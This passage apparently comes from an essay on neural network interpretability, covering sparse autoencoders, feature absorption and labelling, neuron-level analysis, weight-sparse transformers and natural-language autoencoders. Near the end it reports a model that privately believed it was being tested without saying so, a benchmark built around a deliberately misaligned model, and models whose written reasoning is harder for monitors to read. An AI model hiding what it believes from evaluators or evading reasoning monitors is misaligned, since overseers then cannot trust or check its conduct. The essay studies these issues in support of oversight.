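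The column rule works for numbers of any length, but *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all did poorly as numbers got longer. Two kinds of mistake made up between 63 and 92 percent of each model's errors. The model either shifted a number out of line or made a carrying mistake, in which it carried when the digits added up to 9 or failed to carry when they added up to 10. The column rule treats a total of 9 the same as a total of 3, so the carrying mistakes suggest that the models estimate whether to carry.

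These carry errors seem to occur independently. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong 2 percent of the time, its chance of correctly adding two numbers with ten such carries is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent. A person who sometimes slipped in column addition would also get fewer sums right as the number of carries grew, but we would attribute the errors to the person rather than to the rule.

A person can use the column rule to add 36 and 59 in seconds, so it easily passes the test of simulatability. Multiplying once by each of Llama 3.1's roughly eight billion weights, at ten seconds each, would take a person more than 2,000 years. The three accounts are much easier to follow, but each leaves out a lot. In the 18-layer model alone, 2,931 features are prominent on two-digit sums.

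The models do better on decodability. We can work out the last digit of a number from its angle on the circle of period 10, and the plots of all 10,000 sums show exactly which sums activate each of Haiku's features. The models also decompose to some extent, since researchers can disturb the last digit without disturbing the estimate of size. But an intervention doesn't always have the effect we would expect from the labels, as when Haiku answered 91.

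The column rule is the least faithful explanation. It gives the right answer for every two-digit sum and matches Haiku's own description of its method, but Haiku doesn't add that way. The pathways, heuristics and circles are more faithful. When researchers changed parts of the models, the answers changed roughly as expected. All three are still approximations. For example, when Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important units with their fitted formulas, the model kept only about 75 percent of the performance it had with the real values.

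## Whether sparse features remove opacity or move it

Researchers could work out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 only after training a second network to describe Haiku. The second network's features had labels such as "ends in 5", which Haiku's own units lacked. A defender of rules could object that if these features depend on how someone happened to train the second network, or if their labels are wrong, the obscurity has only moved into the description.

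### One network, many dictionaries

In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained several sparse autoencoders on the same part of the same model with the same data, changing only the random seed. When each autoencoder learned a dictionary of about 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B, only around 30 percent of the features were shared between runs. Some autoencoder designs were more stable than others. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, but not a list of the features the network really uses.

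The size of the dictionary matters too. Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. But the larger dictionary's features weren't basic units either, since the team could break down a feature for Einstein into features for things like scientists, Germany and fame. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, calls their argument preliminary because it relies on only two autoencoders.

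Grindrod gives an example of how this can happen. A small dictionary might have five features, for circle, square, red, blue and green. A larger one might instead have six, one for each combination of colour and shape, such as "blue square". With 20 colours and 20 shapes, the first method needs 40 features and the second needs 400, but the training procedure still rewards the second. Suppose "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and the sparsity penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the strengths, as in the earlier example. Describing a blue square with two features of strength 1 gives a penalty of 0.2. A single feature that points midway between the two directions needs a strength of √2, or about 1.41, which gives a penalty of only 0.14. Both descriptions rebuild the activity exactly, so training favours the single feature if the dictionary has room for it.

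Reducing the sparsity penalty in the same way can damage a general feature. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for women's names and another for the name "Lily". Both should be active on "Lily", which would add 0.2 to the penalty. The penalty is lower if the "Lily" feature also encodes that Lily is a woman's name and the general feature stays inactive on that word. The general feature then represents women's names other than "Lily", though anyone who looked at a sample of its activity would probably label it "women's names".

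David Chanin and colleagues named this problem feature absorption in 2024. One feature they studied seemed to detect words that start with S, but it didn't activate on "short", where a more specific feature activated instead. They found absorption across hundreds of autoencoders, and changing their size or sparsity didn't solve it.

One partial remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues designed in 2025. It sorts its features into nested groups, and the smallest group has to reconstruct the network's activity on its own, which encourages its features to be general. Grindrod reports that this reduces both problems, but the features in Grindrod's own sample are not sorted very neatly by generality. The most general group includes a feature for error handling in one kind of computer code, while the most specific includes one for the word "the".

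The program a computer runs is the faithful account of what it does, even though two programmers could write different rules for the same task. The odd-and-even machine, for example, could have two states or four. A defender of networks might say that rules therefore have the same problem as dictionaries, but the original network runs neither of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries. If two dictionaries describe its activity equally well, we need some further reason to say that one is closer to the mechanism.

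### What the features leave out

A dictionary doesn't rebuild a layer's activity perfectly. For Haiku, the reconstruction error was 21.7 percent. How much this matters depends on how the rest of the network uses the missing part, so researchers often insert the rebuilt activity into the model and see how much worse its predictions get.

The results can overstate how well an autoencoder preserves a model's performance. Suppose a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, is normally 2.0. Silencing a layer raises the loss to 12, while replacing the layer's activity with the autoencoder's version raises it to 2.3. One could then report that the autoencoder recovers 97 percent of the loss, because it avoids 9.7 of the 10 points of damage. But silencing a whole layer does so much damage that almost anything would score well by comparison, and the last few tenths of a point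 of loss are the hardest to eliminate in training.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, therefore compared the damage with the performance of weaker models. By this estimate, inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a circuit usually means inserting autoencoders at several layers, which could make the damage worse. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, found this plausible but said the damage is hard to convert accurately into computing power. Nanda also guessed that autoencoders could be useful despite the damage.

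The part of the activity that the dictionary misses contains some structure. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that a linear formula could predict about half of this error from the original activity. An explanation built only from the features may therefore leave out part of the mechanism.

Someone who reads a feature dictionary can't be sure that the important step isn't in the part of the network's activity that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Rule programs have no such remainder. MYCIN's rules, for example, left out the reasons behind them but included everything the program used to reach its conclusions.

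### Whether the labels are right

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, and they often give this job to a language model. Grindrod shows how the result can go wrong with a word from *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator speaks of "growing grim about the mouth". In a dictionary that Anthropic researchers published in 2023 for a very small language model, only four features contributed noticeably to the activity on "growing":

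| Label | Does it fit? |
|---|---|
| The word "grow" and its forms | Yes |
| Words that end in "-ing" | Yes |
| Words that predict "me", "myself" or "I" | Yes, since the narrator is the subject |
| Physical actions that involve force or effort | Not really |

The fourth feature fits, but its label is wrong. The texts that activate it most include "his knees flexed" and "her nostrils flared", so it seems to respond to verbs about body parts. Grindrod chose this example because it is unusually clean. For most words, more features are active and some are hard to interpret.

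Even an accurate description of when a feature is active may not reveal what it does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features that were both active on the word "green" and both raised the scores of words for green. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the second had no effect. The first led to features for naming colours, while the second led to features for writing colours as codes in web pages. When they asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

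Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of similar-looking features. In each group, one feature changed the model's answer to a particular question. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one. On their scale, 0 means the right feature always came first, and random guessing would score 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
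| The same, plus the words it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| Texts, plus the later features it feeds | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual information was therefore barely better than guessing. This is a small, preliminary test, and the groups were deliberately hard, whereas an ordinary dictionary also contains many features that nobody would confuse. Still, it shows that a feature can be decodable without being faithful, meaning that we may know quite well what it stands for and still be wrong to say that it produced the answer.

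In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and scored the feature labels with a standard automated method. The scores were similar to those for trained transformers. Even a random network turns the word "salt" into the same starting pattern each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "salt" that comes from the text and not from anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues did find signs that trained networks have more abstract features. But a high interpretability score is still weak evidence that someone has found the network's mechanism, and interventions such as the ones on the colour of grass are much better evidence.

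### A code book with millions of entries

Gallistel complained that neuroscientists have no code book for memory. A feature dictionary is a sort of code book, and it partly meets that need. Researchers can use it both to read a network's activations and to change them. In 2024, a team at Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude until the model described itself as the bridge.

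But Gallistel also wanted to know in advance which pattern a new fact would produce. Researchers fit a dictionary to activity already recorded, so it has no entry for a fact that didn't come up. Binary notation, by contrast, has rules for combining digits that also cover numbers nobody has written down. Grindrod calls the result of training an autoencoder "a flat dictionary" because it contains little information about how its entries are related.

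The circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in language models come closer to what Gallistel asked for. A formula gives the position of each number from 0 to 99, so one doesn't need a hundred separate entries. But the formula describes only numbers, and researchers had to suspect a pattern before they could find the formula.

The number of features is a separate problem. The 2023 dictionary had 4,096 features, and the largest one from the following year had 34 million. A person reading one label a second for eight hours a day would need more than four years of working days to read all 34 million. Those features also form about 578 trillion pairs, and any pair might matter if its two features affect the output differently together than they do separately. The task is much smaller for a single run, because only a few hundred features are active at each token. A person might therefore be able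 to follow one run without understanding the whole model, as with Lipton's decision tree.

### The strong feature hypothesis

So far these look like engineering problems, which better autoencoders might solve. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 that the goal itself might also be flawed. Smith separated two claims that researchers often treated as one. The weak claim is that networks represent some things as directions in their activity, and Smith thought the evidence for it was good. The strong claim is that everything a network does consists of operations on such directions, each with a simple meaning. Only the strong claim implies that a large enough dictionary would describe a network completely.

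Smith gives several reasons for doubt. One is that a network might count how many times it has repeated some internal step. That count would be a valid variable, but it wouldn't correspond to anything in the text, so nobody could label it by looking at the texts that activate it. Only someone who already understood the procedure that used the count could make sense of it.

Explaining a model by its features can also lead to a regress. Suppose someone asks how a model recognises Arabic, and the answer is that it has an Arabic feature. We then need to know what activates the feature. It might respond only to letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might be sensitive to grammar, and these are very different abilities. If every such answer has to mention a further feature, the explanation never ends. At some point, a part of the network must do its job without using a representation of how to do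 it.

Smith takes this point from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit. A chess program can move its knights correctly without containing any statement of how knights move, because many separate circuits could together produce only legal moves. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a designer can wire rules into a classical machine, so tacit knowledge isn't special to networks, but the designer of a classical machine can tell us which rule the wiring carries out.

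A long catalogue might get in the way of understanding. Smith compares it to Jorge Luis Borges's story about Funes, a man with a perfect memory who invents a separate name for every number and can't see why this is the opposite of a number system. Similarly, the dictionary with one feature for each coloured shape would describe every example correctly but hide the fact that colour and shape are separate.

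Smith later said that the original argument had been too cautious and that the strong hypothesis is wrong, although autoencoders are still useful for exploring a network. The regress argument seems to rule out a list of features as a complete explanation. It is less effective against attribution graphs, which also show how features cause one another. A graph can end in connections between features, just as a description of the odd-and-even network ends in the rule that each unit follows.

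Grindrod, whose main question is about meaning, raises a similar doubt. Language models place words with similar meanings close together, which suggests holism, the view that words get their meanings from their relations to one another. Features seemed to suggest instead that a model builds a word's meaning from simpler parts, so that "king", for example, might consist of masculine, royal and leader. Grindrod argues by analogy that features can add up to the model's activity without being parts of meanings. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, we could reuse many of the columns to rebuild other words, but no column would carry a piece of a word's meaning.

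Strengthening a feature often changes a model's output in a way that fits the feature's label. Nothing similar is true of the columns, so cutting up paper is an imperfect comparison. Grindrod accepts that features can have causal effects, but the features in Grindrod's samples, such as references to air conditioning or to pilots' credentials, don't seem to be the basic ingredients of other meanings. A dictionary with tens of millions of features also has far more entries than a language has words. Grindrod concludes that features are at the same level as words and belong to the same web of similarities. If this is right, a feature is a weaker kind of part than the decomposability test requires, because its meaning depends partly on its neighbours.

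Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi are more hopeful. They argued in 2025 that trained networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. The modular arithmetic network is a good example, since mathematicians could recognise its method. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the project depends on the assumption that people can understand the explanations a network contains, which they call explanatory optimism. Smith's examples suggest that a network might contain an explanation that a list of labelled directions leaves out, though they don't show that explanatory optimism is false.

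### Whether features are useful

If features captured what a network really uses, we might expect them to be useful for practical tasks. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team that included Smith and Nanda tested this on the task of detecting harmful requests. They compared classifiers built from features with a linear probe, a single unit like the one that ran the fan, trained directly on the model's activity. The probe did better, most clearly on kinds of request missing from its training data. The team then cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders.

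AxBench, a test that Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published the same year, compared ways of detecting a concept in a model's activity and of steering the model towards it. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model best. A simple method did well at detection. It takes the model's average activity on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either task.

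*Steering LLMs?* (2026) replies to AxBench and argues, contrary to its conclusion, that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at steering. It uses AxBench's ratings on the model Gemma-2-9b-it, with material from several Stack Exchange forums.

The two results may conflict less than their titles do. To steer with a dictionary, someone first has to choose a feature, usually by its label. If the label describes when a feature is active but not how it affects the output, they can easily choose the wrong one, as with the two features for green. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov reported in 2025 that steering worked two to three times better once they had removed features with little effect on the output. So part of the poor performance probably came from the labels rather than the features.

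These tests also measure something other than transparency. A linear probe can detect harmful requests very well without explaining how a model recognises them, and it works only if someone already knows what to look for and has examples of it. A dictionary can reveal something nobody was looking for. That is a real advantage for exploring a network, but it does not show that the network has become as clear as a set of rules.

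### Training a network to be readable

Researchers can train a network to be easier to interpret instead of trying to interpret an ordinary one. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described transformers in which almost all the weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each unit can therefore affect only a few others, which makes it harder for the network to spread one step of a computation over many units.

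Gao and colleagues tested these models on 20 simple Python tasks, each with two possible next tokens. One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. To find the circuit for a task, they removed as many units as they could while the model still did the task well. They fixed each removed unit at its average activity, so it could no longer carry information about the particular text.

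The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full:

1. One unit in an early layer detects a quotation mark of either kind.
2. A second unit shows whether the mark is single or double.
3. At the end of the text, an attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it.
4. The model outputs the matching mark.

Circuits in the sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller than circuits for the same tasks in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

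Another task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, which depends on how deeply it is nested. The model detects opening brackets and averages this signal over the text so far. Unlike a count, the average falls as more tokens follow the brackets. Two brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among a hundred give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. This successful prediction strongly supports the explanation, because a rule for matching brackets would never produce those mistakes.

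The main drawback of the sparse models is that they need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to make them much larger without making them harder to interpret. They tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two at each layer. Their results were preliminary, and a bridge brings back the old problem of having to trust that the translation is accurate.

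Weight sparsity is currently too inefficient to explain the models people actually use, but it shows that a network can learn a task from examples and still have parts with plain meanings. The networks in these experiments are as connectionist as any others, so their clarity comes from how few connections they have.

### Reading the neurons directly

Some researchers now think that ordinary networks never needed a dictionary. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah had found that a car feature in an image model seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They thought the model was storing the car feature in neurons it also used for dogs. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons, so the combination wasn't storing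 anything.

Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if you count each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Many neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs started with a single job and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

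Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this more systematically on a larger Qwen model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons. When they silenced the weakest 92.2 percent of the activity in those groups, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is easy because random text is usually about something else. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activity with activity predicted from its description, which repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage.

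Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 helps produce the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the two texts would think the neuron had unrelated functions, and an automated description of when it is active doesn't mention "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

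If these results hold up, much of the apparent muddle in networks came from asking when a neuron is active instead of what it does. The results would also remove the problem of choosing a dictionary, because the neurons are the parts the network runs. But Cammarata concedes that the 90 percent figure depends on how much weak activity one counts and on what one regards as a single job. For example, "Do it yourself" and "iy" belong together only once we know the neuron's history.

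*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 286,000 neurons would need 33 days to explain a single token. An account based on Haiku's features is much shorter, with about 235 active per token, but it leaves more out. The comparison is rough because the models and standards differ, but it suggests that a dictionary shortens an explanation partly by making it less complete.

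Neurons do fairly well in practical tests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that steering models with neurons works about as well as using trained methods. Neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and Google DeepMind found much the same weakness in sparse features.

### Translating activity into text

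Another approach describes a model's activity in ordinary language instead of breaking it into a list of parts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy writes a description of a pattern of activity, and the second tries to rebuild the activity from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activity is close to the original.

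The method resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses a passage of text instead of a list of features. This avoids the problem of the flat dictionary, because English has rules for combining words. A description can state that a user is probably a nurse who is worried about a patient, which a list such as "nurse, worry, patient" would leave ambiguous.

Anthropic used these descriptions to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. They showed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output. On a benchmark where AI agents must find what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to the descriptions did better than those without.

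However, the training rewards any text from which the second copy can rebuild the activity, even if the text is false. Suppose the first copy always wrote "tired" when the activity stood for "suspicious", and the second copy learned to reverse the change. The reconstruction would be perfect, but the description would mislead readers. Such a private code is less likely because both copies start out as ordinary language models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the descriptions became more informative during training. They checked their case studies with other methods as well, which was necessary because accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true.

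This method moves the opacity into its new code book, a pair of language models that are each about as hard to understand as the model they describe. A reader who wants to know why the first copy wrote "nurse" still has to explain a language model's output. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is long, but anyone can inspect a single entry and see which direction it stands for.

The descriptions may also suit some kinds of activity better than others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that language models can report and reason with a limited set of representations, while a much larger amount of their processing is automatic. A belief about being tested could well be in the reportable set. Haiku's rough estimate that a sum is near 92 probably isn't, since Haiku described a different method when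 asked. Text descriptions might therefore be good at showing what a model is concerned with but poor at showing how it calculates.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding networks by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact, according to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Translating network activity into text has been easier. Anthropic bases some of the monitors on its deployed models on tools of this kind, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

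Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and six colleagues said they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress.

Neither decision shows that a full account is impossible. Jack Lindsey's reasons concern urgency as much as difficulty. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the output may miss more of what the model is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A monitor can be useful before anyone understands the whole network, because its users can test it on cases where they already know what the model was doing. A monitor that passes those tests may still not show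 how the network reached its answer.
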